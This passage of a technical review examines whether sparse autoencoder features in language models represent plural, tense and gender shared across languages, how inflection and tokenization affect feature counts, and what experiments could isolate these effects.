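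Splitting words into several tokens does not explain the later fall in lexeme accuracy. English words, most of which are single tokens for Qwen, lose almost as much accuracy after the first quarter of the layers as Turkish words do. In the model trained only on Turkish, accuracy also falls, from 0.98 at the input to 0.61 by the last layer. Given the high input score, that model's tokenizer must keep most of the test words whole, or at least leave a last piece that identifies the lexeme.

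A more likely cause is that late layers shift from representing the current word to predicting the next one. Kaplan and colleagues suggest this for their own results, which also peak in the middle layers and then decline. Splitting could still add to the decline in Turkish, and Li and Subramani note that a word's last piece may not be the best place to look. They report how often tokenizers split words for English only, so we can't tell from their results how much splitting contributes. Comparing split and unsplit Turkish words at each layer would answer that question.

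### What separate directions allow a dictionary to do

A linear probe and the encoder of an SAE feature do nearly the same calculation, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. If a linear probe can pick out almost all plurals, a single feature with the right weights could be active on almost all of them. If a plural feature still missed many plurals, the fault would lie in the dictionary, not the model. This argument can't yet be made for the Turkish lexeme features, because nobody has shown that a probe trained on some forms of *kitap* recognises the others.

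Separate directions don't protect a general feature from being merged, though, because the earlier arithmetic on merging already assumed that the model had them.

Probe accuracy also doesn't show how large a direction is. A probe can detect a small direction that an SAE would miss. Makelov and colleagues' SAEs, for example, missed most of the weaker names in GPT-2. To predict what a dictionary will learn, researchers would need to measure the sizes of the plural and lexeme directions and the angle between them. None of the probing studies here reports either for inflected words.

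When a word is split into several tokens, its features may be spread over them. In *kitap* + *lar*, for example, a *kitap* feature might be active on the first token but not on the second, where a plural feature or a whole-form feature is active instead. Someone who checks only the last token would record a gap in the *kitap* feature, although a search of the text for every token on which the feature is active would still find the word. This spread also complicates any comparison of how many features different languages use.

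## Do different words and languages share one feature for plural, past or gender?

A plural feature can be general in two independent ways, by covering many words or by covering many languages. The table shows four kinds of feature that would respond to *kitaplar* ('books').

| | Responds to one language | Responds to many languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Responds to many words** | all Turkish plurals | all plurals |
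| **Responds to one word** | *kitaplar* | *kitaplar*, English "books", French *livres* |

Several studies have found features for number, gender or tense that respond to many languages. They provide much less evidence about whether those features respond to every word they should, or miss some because of splitting and absorption.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested Llama-3-8B, which was trained mainly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. Both models have eight billion parameters. They trained a Gated SAE on the residual stream halfway through each model, using mostly English text. In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines which features are active and another sets their strengths, so that the sparsity penalty does not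 reduce the strengths.

The grammatical labels came from treebanks in Aya's 23 languages, which include Turkish and Polish. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each grammatical value, such as plural, in each language to predict whether a sentence contained that value. The probe's input was the sum of the activations of all the tokens in the sentence, so the input did not identify which word had that value.

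They then ranked the SAE's features by their influence on each probe. Their method, attribution patching, uses the slope of the probe's score to estimate how much the score would change if a feature's strength changed. In this case the effect has a simple form, because the probe is linear and reads the same layer that the SAE rebuilds. If *w* is the probe's list of weights and *t* runs over the tokens of a sentence, removing feature *i* lowers the score by

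$$(w \cdot d_i) \sum_t f_i(x_t)$$

A feature therefore ranks high if its direction agrees with the probe's and it is strongly active on many tokens.

Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared them across languages. The Jaccard overlap was as high as 50 per cent, which means about 21 of the 32 features were shared. Overlap was greater for values that more languages mark, such as number, and was mostly similar in the two models. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it. The researchers read text that activated the shared features and could interpret many of them, including one for plural nouns and one for the past tense.

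For comparison, features for two different grammatical values overlapped by 13.9 per cent on average, well below 50 per cent. Sentence length could still account for some of the overlap, and the paper reports no control for it. Summed activations grow with length, and a long sentence is more likely to contain a plural, so a feature that is active on most tokens in any language could help every probe.

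### Removing the shared features

Brinkmann and colleagues also removed features and measured how well the probes still worked. They called a feature multilingual if it was among the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama-3-8B, removing all the multilingual features reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it to 64 per cent.

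The second number is more interesting because it suggests that a fairly small set of features carries most of the grammatical signal in many languages at once. Removing the most widely shared quarter of the features did almost all the damage to the probe. Two languages is still a low bar for calling a feature multilingual, and removing features chosen for their influence on a probe will naturally hurt it.

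### Why do singular and masculine share features?

Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6 per cent of their multilingual features, about three times the average for a pair of values. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to word forms that express both. French *il* ('he') is masculine and singular, and changing either value gives a different word, *elle* ('she') or *ils* ('they'). Many adjectives in French and Hebrew also have a separate form for each combination of gender and number.

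If the SAE has single features for "masculine singular", this is composition, and it would be the best evidence so far that fused forms lead to merged features. But the probe data could produce the same overlap without any merging. A sentence containing *il* is an example of both masculine and singular, so a pure masculine feature helps to predict that the sentence contains a singular word. The connection is even closer in German and Russian, where adjectives distinguish gender only in the singular, so a distinctively masculine ending is always singular. A probe for singular would therefore give weight to the masculine direction, and the ranking would list the masculine feature under both values.

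Testing single words would distinguish the two explanations. French has *petit* (masculine singular), *petite* (feminine singular) and *petits* (masculine plural), all meaning 'small'. A merged feature would be active only on *petit*. A masculine feature would also be active on *petits*, and a singular feature on *petite*. Another test would compare the overlap between plural and dative in Polish, which fuses them in one ending, and in Turkish, which doesn't. If fusion causes the overlap, it should be larger in Polish. Without a test like this, the 40.6 per cent is weak evidence of composition, since sentence-level labels would create some overlap anyway.

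### Changing the grammar of a translation

Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama-3-8B translate short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish to test whether the shared features affect what a model writes. They picked one multilingual feature by hand for each concept and, at each generated token, set it to a multiple of its highest recorded strength. They tested only number and tense in Turkish because it has no grammatical gender. One of their Turkish pairs contrasts *hemşire … değil* ('the nurse is not') with *hemşireler … değiller* ('the nurses are not').

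They then fed the new translation back to the model without any intervention. They counted the change as a success if the probe labelled the new translation differently from the original. Intervening on a single feature was often enough, although for some concepts it often failed. Other grammatical values rarely changed along with the intended one. The researchers had to tune the strength of the intervention for each concept and language, and extreme strengths sometimes produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Some features with a large effect on a probe seemed to have less effect on the text.

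So the same direction can change number in Turkish and in English. However, the experiment tests only the feature's decoder, and absorption is a problem in the encoder. A plural feature that never activates on *kitaplar* could still produce plurals when a researcher forces it on.

### English plurals in detail

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied a single grammatical value in one language much more closely. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, and trained SAEs on its token embeddings and on what each component adds to the residual stream.

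They used pairs of prompts such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". First they looked for features whose strengths on the singular and plural prompts hardly overlapped. Then they ran the plural prompt again, but gave the feature the strength it has in the singular one, and also did the reverse. To see what this did to the next verb, they compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs and combined the results into one score, *B*, for how strongly the model favours singular verbs. The effect of removing a plural feature is then

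$$\frac{B_{\text{plural, changed}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

This score is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model comes to favor singular verbs as strongly as it does for the singular prompt. An equivalent score measures the effect of adding the feature to a singular prompt.

They repeated the search on the input vectors of two larger models. The table gives the number of plural features that scored above 0.2 in either direction on at least one of three sentence types, and the range of scores for each model's main feature.

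| Model | Plural features | Main feature removed from plurals | Main feature added to singulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.47 to 1.10 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.33 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.96 |

Nearly all the number features were stronger on plural nouns. Features for singular nouns appeared only in Pythia's longest sentences and once in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that these models mark the plural and treat singular as the default. In Pythia, a feature near the output favours singular verbs unless a plural noun suppresses it. Removing the plural was easier than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama. The earlier count of features for Turkish nouns assumed that unmarked settings such as singular need no feature, and these results support that assumption, at least for English.

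They also suggest another explanation for the overlap between singular and masculine. If a model has no feature for singular, a probe for singular must rely on something else, such as the absence of plural features or the presence of masculine ones. This is speculative, because Solinsky and Pakhomov looked mostly at English input vectors, while Brinkmann and colleagues looked at many languages in the middle of the model.

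Pythia's plural features divide nouns by meaning. One is strongest on people and organisations, such as "women" and "companies". Another is strongest on objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third covers art, religion and communication, such as "poems" and "saints". The groups overlap, and "students" is among the top words for both the first and the third. This pattern looks more like the overlapping groups of names that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, and is neither a factored code nor a whole-form code. The division by meaning also occurred in a Matryoshka SAE, a design meant to discourage splitting.

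Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that some of the splitting in their dictionaries is spurious, because certain pairs of features behaved almost identically. They also report that Pythia marks plural nouns with more features than affect the verb, but they don't say how many. The eight in the table are therefore a minimum. In each of the larger models, one feature dominated in all three sentence types, so a dictionary can represent the English plural fairly compactly.

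Their method would probably miss absorption, though. It measures a feature's strength by how far the activation extends along the feature's direction, and omits the step that switches weak features off. If the SAE normally left its plural feature off on "books", this measure would still be high, because the activation for "books" contains the plural direction.

One of their failed leads shows why it matters when a feature is active. Forcing one feature to a high strength at the end of prompts like "The men that the dog sees" strongly promoted plural verbs, so the feature seemed to track the number of the main subject, "men". But without this intervention, its strength followed the number of the other noun, "dog". A researcher who had only steered with the feature would have misidentified its role.

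Pythia shows a small sign of sharing across languages here too. Its main feature for producing plural verbs promotes English "are" and "have", as well as Portuguese *são* and French *sont* (both 'are') and Italian *hanno* ('have').

### Tense in eight languages

English marks the past by inflecting the verb but marks the future with separate words, so tense lets us compare the two methods within one language. In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied tense in Llama-3.1-8B using English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. They generated past, present and future versions of clauses from treebanks and trained probes on the activations at the main verb.

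A probe trained on one language worked best on related languages, especially within the Romance family. Most transferred poorly to Hindi and to Thai, which has no tense inflection. The researchers also trained probes on seven languages and tested them on the eighth. Past tense transferred best, while present and future fell towards chance in the Romance languages. Tense therefore looks less widely shared than Brinkmann and colleagues' results might suggest. But this test is harder, because a probe has to work in a language it wasn't trained on, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language.

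Tumurchuluun and colleagues then trained SAEs on Wikipedia text in seven languages, not including German, and looked at how the features grouped English sentences. Future sentences formed a tight cluster, but past and present sentences mixed together. They attribute this to the future being marked by the constant word "will", while past forms may end in "-ed" or be irregular. We would expect this result if separate words produce cleaner features than inflection does, but it is only one comparison in one language.

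For the steering test, the model answered multiple-choice questions such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with "barks", "barked" and "will bark" as options. The researchers selected features for each English tense and multiplied their strengths at layer 15, layer 16 or both. They also tried the same features in German. The table gives accuracy by question type for some of the settings with a multiplier of 5.

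| Language | Features strengthened | Past questions | Present questions | Future questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| English | Past, layer 15 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| English | Present, both layers | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| English | Future, layer 15 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| German | None | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| German | Past, layer 15 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
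| German | Present, both layers | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| German | Future, layer 15 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The largest gains in English were 11 points, for present and future. The English features also helped with past and present in German but not with future. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suspect this is because German word order puts the cues to tense in different places. The lack of German in the SAEs' training text might also have contributed.

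These features are not very specific to one tense. Strengthening the English past features raised accuracy on past questions by 3 points but on future questions by 9. At layer 15, all four past features and all five present features are also among the eleven future features. The present features give the most convincing result. In both languages they improved answers to present questions and worsened answers to past ones, as expected if they push the model towards present-tense verbs.

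Setting the past-tense features to zero at both layers lowered English accuracy on past-tense questions only from 0.81 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that other features carry the same information, which would fit with tense being split over many features. But the questions also contain the word "Yesterday", so the model could also get the answer from that word.

### Shared directions without a dictionary

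Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided SAEs altogether. They point out that SAEs find seemingly interpretable features even in untrained models, and that the features vary from one training run to the next. Instead, they searched for a single direction that controls number. Take two sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, with activations *b* and *s* at the same place in the model. If *a* is a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces the part of *b* that lies along *a* with the corresponding part of *s*:

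$$b' = b + \big((s - b) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

Researchers trained a direction on one language so that applying it would switch the model's next word, for instance from "is" to "are". They then applied the same direction to other languages. They did this for subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender and one type of question, in four models and fifteen languages in total.

The directions transferred across languages consistently better than in control tests, and transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. They also generally worked with continuations that had not appeared in training, so they were not just tied to particular words. Because the researchers measured the model's own predictions on new sentence pairs, these results are better evidence than the SAE studies that models have a number direction common to many words and languages. If a dictionary for one of these models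 has no general plural feature, the problem is probably in the dictionary rather than the model. However, the fifteen languages did not include Turkish or Polish.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They had models from five families conjugate verbs in 29 languages and identified the heads that mattered for choosing the right form. These heads were more alike among the 24 languages whose verbs agree with their subjects than between those languages and languages without agreement.

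English fell in between, but it resembled the inflecting languages more in the third person singular, where its verbs change form ("she walks"). English findings about agreement are therefore most likely to carry over when they come from the few places where English inflects. This doesn't show that the languages share a feature, though, because two languages can use the same head but different directions.

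Gender may be shared less widely than number. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) cites earlier work in which gender information transferred better between languages with similar gender categories, while whether the languages were related mattered less. Its own results are for Spanish and French, which both have masculine and feminine, and may not hold for a language with three genders. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that dictionaries also contain features tied to a single language. Gender could therefore be represented partly by these features and partly by shared ones.

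### Could whole-form features go unnoticed?

A plural feature shared by 23 languages could still be inactive on the most common plurals in each of them. Brinkmann and colleagues could have found such a feature if they had tested the dictionary discussed earlier. Its plural feature misses 20 common forms that make up 30 per cent of the plurals in ordinary text, and each of those forms might have its own feature.

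The overlap between languages would look much the same. The probes learn from the model's activations, so gaps in a feature can't affect their training. The ranking adds up a feature's effect over all tokens. The plural feature would be active on 70 per cent of plurals and the average whole-form feature on 1.5 per cent. If each has the same effect when active, the plural feature's total effect would be about 47 times as large, and it would rank near the top in every language despite its gaps. Steering would also work, since it doesn't depend on when the feature is normally active.

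Removing features gives more informative results. After the shared plural feature is removed, the 20 whole-form features would still supply the plural direction on their own words, so the probe should still recognise some plural sentences. Suppose half the test sentences contain exactly one plural and the rest contain none. A probe that still detected the 20 forms would correctly classify 30 per cent of the plural sentences and all of those without plurals, for an accuracy of 65 per cent. If the plural sentences had two plurals each, 51 per cent of them would contain at least one of the 20 forms, and accuracy would be about 76 per cent. Brinkmann and colleagues observed 61 per cent, which is lower than both.

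This is weak evidence against absorption on such a large scale. The 61 per cent is an average over many grammatical values. Removing many features also lowers every sentence's score, which could push even sentences with a detectable plural below the probe's threshold. And a feature that responds to "books", *livres* and *kitaplar* but to no other plural would count as multilingual, so the researchers might have removed it along with the general ones.

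Some of the features that languages don't share could also be whole-form features. Even at 50 per cent overlap, about 11 of the 32 features in each language have no match in the other, and the paper doesn't classify them by what they respond to. Some may respond to common Turkish plurals, and others may just reflect the topics of the Turkish treebank.

Brinkmann and colleagues have released their SAEs, so someone could run the treebank test outlined earlier on their shared plural feature. A noun would count as missed only if the feature is inactive on all of its tokens. If absorption is common, the missed nouns should include everyday words such as *kitaplar*.

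## Do languages with more inflection use more features?

If a dictionary gave common Turkish plurals such as *kitaplar* ('books') their own features, it would need more entries for Turkish than for English. Several studies have counted features by language, but they use two different measures. One is density, the average number of features active on a token (L0), computed separately for each language. The other is the number of dictionary entries that serve mainly one language.

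Inflection can push density (the number of active features per token) and dictionary size in opposite directions. If a tokenizer keeps the Turkish word *kitaplarımızda* ('in our books') whole, a factored code activates four features on one token. English spreads the same four over "in", "our" and "books", for a density of 1.33. With whole-form features, the density is 1 in both languages, but the dictionary needs far more entries for Turkish because each noun has 84 slots. High density in an inflected language would therefore suggest a factored code rather than splitting. But if the tokenizer divides the Turkish word into four tokens and each activates only the feature for its own piece, the factored code also has a density of 1.

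### Density in 61 languages

The widest comparison of densities so far appears to be Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* (2026), which studies a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages. The model has one balanced version and three versions adapted to particular regions. The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36 in each version, using text balanced across languages. They then ran the model on about 1,000 sentences in each of 61 languages from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in many languages.

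In the balanced version, an average Irish token activates about 645 features, an English token 143 and a Gujarati token 90. Welsh is second at 398. Without the two Celtic languages, the range is much narrower, from 90 for Gujarati to about 218 for Yoruba and Malagasy.

The researchers argue that tokenization doesn't explain this range. The correlation between a language's density and how finely the tokenizer cuts its text is −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with 61 languages. They expected any effect of fine cutting to raise density, but it could just as well lower it, because a smaller piece of text contains less to represent. Their count of features per character supports this second possibility. Gujarati rises from last place to the middle, with about 74, compared with about 30 for European languages and 223 for Irish. Dividing features per token by features per character gives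 only 1.2 characters per token in Gujarati and 2.9 in Irish. Total features per sentence would be a fairer comparison, since the sentences have the same content in every language, but the researchers don't report this.

The way these SAEs decide which features are active could also produce a gap. In training, a BatchTopK rule allowed an average of 64 active features per token. After training, each feature has a fixed threshold, and about 140 features pass theirs on an average token. An ordinary TopK SAE would show no gap, because every token has exactly *K* active features. If the model's activation vectors are longer for Irish than for English, more features will pass their thresholds on Irish text, even if it involves no more concepts. This is a conjecture, but comparing the vectors' lengths would be an easy way to check it. Cohere Labs mention a related possibility, that the SAE reconstructs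 activations for some languages from more but weaker features.

They do not settle what the gap means, and they warn against reading it as a measure of quality. In 30 Thai answers from the model, the activity of Thai features had almost no correlation with answer quality (0.05), although 30 answers are too few to rule out a weak relationship. All the measurements come from one layer, one width and one training run per version.

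### Does density follow inflection?

Cohere Labs did not compare density with inflection, but other sources allow a rough check. *UniMorph 2.0* (2018), a database of inflected forms, lists 201,024 forms for 10,185 Polish lexemes, or about 20 each. Irish averages about 14 and Welsh about 58. The measure used earlier for verbs counts grammatical categories. Bickel and Nichols give 6 to 7 for Yoruba (*Datapoint Yoruba / Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*) and 2 to 3 for English (*Datapoint English / Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*).

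| Language | Features per token | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 645 | about 14 forms per lexeme |
| Welsh | 398 | about 58 forms per lexeme |
| Yoruba | 218 | 6 to 7 categories on the verb |
| Polish | 215 | about 20 forms per lexeme |
| English | 143 | 2 to 3 categories on the verb |

The table shows no clear relationship. Polish has more forms per lexeme than Irish but a third of the density. Welsh has the most forms, but its figure is based on only 183 lexemes. The averages also depend on how many of the listed lexemes are verbs.

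Yoruba and Polish have nearly the same density, although linguists usually class Yoruba as an isolating language, and its nouns have no plural or case forms. The pair is a weak counterexample to the idea that inflection raises density, because Yoruba's verbs score higher for inflection than those of French, which *Datapoint French / Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb* (Bickel and Nichols) puts at 4 to 5. The count probably treats the short markers of tense and person beside a Yoruba verb as part of the verb, so whether Yoruba is lightly inflected depends on what a linguist counts as one word.

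Nepali is a clearer counterexample. One feature that the researchers checked by hand responds to Nepali verb endings, so the language does conjugate its verbs, but its density is 105, well below that of English. Tokenization may be responsible, since Indic scripts are among those split into the smallest tokens.

A second set of figures also counts against a simple link between inflection and feature use. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B, with 114,688 features, trained on 2,000 spatial-reasoning exercises per language. On one task, L0 is 219 for Arabic and 288 for English, although Arabic is much more heavily inflected. This comparison is weak evidence because the dictionaries were trained on at most about 420,000 tokens, fewer than four per feature, and on only one narrow kind of text. Still, neither study suggests that inflection reliably raises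 density.

### How many features belong to one language?

The number of dictionary entries used bears more directly on the original worry about splitting. Cohere Labs sorted the features of each SAE by the languages and scripts in which they are active. A feature counts as language-specific if at least 60 per cent of its activity is in one language, script-specific if at least half is in one writing system, and universal if its activity is spread widely over scripts. In the balanced version, 76 per cent of features are universal, 6 per cent are script-specific and 1.4 per cent are language-specific. The remaining 16 per cent are mixed.

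The first count of language-specific features was badly wrong. It found 941, of which 752 were Irish. Because an Irish token activates so many features, Irish accounts for a large share of almost any feature's activity. For example, a feature might be active on 10 per cent of Irish tokens and 0.1 per cent of tokens in each of the other 60 languages. With equal amounts of text, 62.5 per cent of its activity would be in Irish, which is enough to label it Irish.

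The researchers corrected for this by scaling each language to the same total activity before comparing shares. If the other languages in the example all have a density of 140, this means dividing their rates by 140 and the Irish rate by 645. The Irish share falls to 27 per cent, and the feature is no longer specific to Irish.

After the correction, 226 language-specific features remain, of which 93 are Irish. Irish and Welsh together still account for 52 per cent of them, and 40 of the 61 languages have at most one. The SAEs for the other three versions of the model have between 197 and 233 such features, so the total is fairly stable.

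These numbers make it unlikely that each inflected language has a large block of entries, at least in this dictionary, but they don't rule out splitting. A dictionary with 16,384 features for 61 languages averages only 269 per language, which leaves little room for whole-form features in any of them. The 76 per cent is also uncertain, because the loose thresholds include some features that are only faintly active in many languages. A whole-form feature shared by many languages could also count as universal here.

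### Language activation probability entropy

Another way to find language-specific features is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which researchers first used on neurons. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that a feature is active on a token of language *k*. These probabilities are divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and LAPE is the entropy of the result:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j} p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} p'_k \ln p'_k$$

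A feature active in only one language scores 0. With 15 languages, a feature equally active in all of them scores ln 15, or about 2.7.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, by Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, adapts this to SAEs and calls the method SAE-LAPE. They used published TopK SAEs with 131,072 features for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and text in 15 languages, including Turkish and Russian. To count as language-specific, a feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of examples in one language. Its activation probability in every other language had to be less than half as high.

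Of about two million features, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages have a similar distribution, while those shared by nine or more are concentrated in the early and middle layers.

The number of features per language does not increase with inflection. Andrylie and colleagues list 37 features for Vietnamese, 26 for Russian, 13 for German and 5 for Spanish. Bickel and Nichols rate Vietnamese verbs as having no inflection, while Spanish verbs have dozens of forms.

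The SAEs' training text is a more plausible explanation. It was 74 per cent English, and the rest was German, Spanish, French and Italian. All five have fewer language-specific features than the other ten languages. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be too narrow to pass the filter. An SAE trained on a lot of English can learn many narrow features for it, each active on few tokens. For a language that barely appears in its training text, it may have only broad features that are active on nearly every token.

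The same filter makes SAE-LAPE unsuitable for detecting splitting. A whole-form feature for *kitaplar* would be active on far fewer than 10 per cent of Turkish tokens, so the method would discard it, however many such features the dictionary had. Even a general feature for a Turkish case could be discarded, since it would have to be active in 98 per cent of examples. The 540 features are therefore only the broadest language-specific ones.

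The filter also has to suit the SAE. Gemma's SAEs have no fixed limit on active features, so *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) counted only the 200 strongest on each token when applying SAE-LAPE to them. A low LAPE score also doesn't show whether a feature responds to a language or to its script. A "Russian" feature might respond only to Cyrillic letters, which researchers can test by romanizing the text.

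### What the Turkish and Russian features respond to

Andrylie and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, describe each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly. In layers 0 to 7, it described the Turkish features as responding to roots, suffixes and other morphemes. Features in layers 8 to 12 were more specialised, for example in verb endings or names. In the last three layers, they responded to whole noun and verb phrases, and to subjects such as law or travel. One Turkish feature in layer 10 was even more active on verb endings in Romance languages.

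The Russian features follow a similar sequence. Those in layers 4 and 6 respond to prefixes, other morphemes and connecting words. The descriptions for layers 7 to 12 mention stems, suffixes, case, tense and aspect (whether an action is complete). Features in later layers link these endings to the meaning of the sentence.

So the dictionary contains broad features for stems and endings, as a partly factored code would require. But the descriptions are too general to show whether one feature covers all the forms of a lexeme or another covers all the words in a case. They are also incomplete. When a language model used them to predict which new sentences would activate a feature, it found only 61 per cent of the activating sentences for Turkish and 52 per cent for Russian.

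In a separate analysis, Andrylie and colleagues multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to predict tokens, to find which tokens the feature promotes. One feature in layer 13 promotes the Russian endings *-akh*, *-kakh*, *-nykh* and *-ovykh*. These endings mark the plural of nouns and adjectives in certain cases, so the feature looks like part of the merged-endings code described earlier. It could also just promote endings with the letter *kh*.

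A feature in layer 15 promotes *-at'*, *-ayte* and *-ayu*, the infinitive, imperative and first person singular endings of one class of verbs. These endings share a vowel but no grammatical value. Both examples concern only what the features promote, not what activates them.

The number of features a language has is also a poor guide to how much the model depends on them. Andrylie and colleagues suppressed all of a language's features at once, by subtracting a tenth of each feature's highest strength, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Suppressing the 26 Russian features raised perplexity on Russian by 1.0, from about 21, while suppressing the 5 Spanish features raised it on Spanish by 18.5, from about 25.

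### One or two strong features per language

Instead of counting how often a feature is active, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how strong it is. Their monolinguality score for feature *s* and language *L* is

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

where *μ* is the feature's average strength in a language and *K* is the number of languages. They computed it on 100 sentences in each of ten languages, using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. At a given layer, one feature usually scored far above the rest, and in some languages a second one also scored highly.

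These features depend on context as well as on the word. In Gemma 2 2B, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more strongly at the end of a Spanish sentence than in isolation, and activated their own language's feature more weakly.

Deng and colleagues then removed the top two features for each language from the model's activations. If *d* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

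$$x' = x - (d \cdot x)\, d$$

When Deng and colleagues removed features specific to one language, the model's prediction error rose much more in that language than in others. In some layers, removing the two French features together raised the error in French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, which they call synergy. This would also happen if the features were partly redundant, so that each could make up for the loss of the other. We would expect this redundancy if "French" had split into two features.

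The edit removes everything along the direction, regardless of which feature put it there, so it shows that the model uses the direction but not how many dictionary entries contain it. Deng and colleagues also rank features instead of counting all those above a threshold, and their languages don't include Turkish, Polish or Russian. Their results suggest that a dictionary needs few entries to mark which language a text is in, which is a separate question from how many it needs to represent that language's inflection.

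### Comparing models trained on one language each

In a multilingual model, languages compete for the same dictionary entries, and the model may have learned some languages better than others. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes avoiding both problems by training SAEs on the Goldfish models, a family of small models for 350 languages. Each model is trained on only one language, and all have the same architecture and training budget.

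They plan to run the same FLORES-200 sentences through two models, record every feature's activity on each sentence, and pair the features of one SAE with those of the other to maximize the total correlation. The average correlation of the pairs measures how similar the dictionaries are. They would then test whether this average is higher for related languages, for languages with similar grammar, and for languages with the same script.

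The plan needs a baseline that breaks the link between the languages, which shuffling the sentences does. Another proposed control shuffles the order of the features before pairing them, but this would not change the score, because the method finds the same best pairs in any order.

Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose this in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"* but report no results, and no SAE results from the proposal appear to have come out by late 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared Goldfish models directly, without SAEs. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1 that is high when two models arrange the same sentences in a similar way. Across 36 language pairs, CKA averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. For English and Uzbek, an agglutinative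 relative of Turkish, it was 0.80 in the middle layer, compared with 0.25 when shuffled.

So heavy inflection doesn't prevent a model from arranging sentences much as an English model does, but individual words match less well. When Zhou and colleagues compared aligned words instead of whole sentences, the average score was 0.38, against 0.03 for shuffled pairs. Differences in inflection could be part of the reason, but so could differences in word meaning and word order.

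Even if the SAE comparison went ahead, pairing features one to one would not identify splitting. If an English plural feature corresponds to ten narrower Turkish ones, the method pairs it with one of them and must pair the other nine with other English features. This would lower the score, but so would a worse Turkish model. A better test would check whether the sum of several Turkish features matches one English feature.

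### A design that would isolate inflection

The quantity to compare is the width a dictionary needs, not its density at a fixed width. Let *Q<sub>L</sub>(m)* be the quality of an SAE with *m* features for language *L*, for example the share of plural nouns on which its plural feature is active. The width needed to reach quality *q* is then

$$W_L(q) = \min \{\, m : Q_L(m) \geq q \,\}$$

If Turkish needs 65,536 features to reach 90 per cent and English needs 16,384, the ratio is 4. To measure this ratio, researchers would have to train SAEs at many widths, with several random seeds and several limits on the number of active features. The limit has to vary because one that is too low can itself cause merging.

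The Goldfish models are a good starting point because their training sets are the same size after adjustment for how much text each language needs to convey the same information. But Turkish and English would still differ in vocabulary, word order and tokenization, so we could not attribute the ratio to inflection by comparing only two languages. A larger sample would help, and languages vary enough in case marking to make one useful. In WALS Online, a database of the world's languages, 100 of 261 languages have no case marking on nouns and 24 have ten or more cases. However, related languages tend to share many other properties, and no sample can balance them all.

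Changing the inflection of a single language would be more decisive. Researchers could rewrite one Turkish training set in three ways and train a small model on each:

| Version | 'In our books' | Expressed as |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating | *kitap lar ımız da* | four separate words |
| Agglutinative | *kitaplarımızda* | a stem and three endings |
| Fusional | *kitap* plus one invented ending | a stem and a single ending for "plural, our, in" |

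The content, topics and word order would be identical, so any difference in the width needed would come from how the language expresses its grammatical values. Each version would also need two tokenizers, one that keeps words whole and one that cuts between stem and ending. Otherwise, the experiment could not separate the effect of inflection from the effect of the number of tokens.

If SAEs learn a separate feature for each whole word form, the second and third versions should need much wider dictionaries than the first. Merged endings would add at most a few dozen features, too few to noticeably affect the overall reconstruction error, so researchers would have to test the plural and case features directly to detect them. No published study appears to have run this experiment with SAEs.

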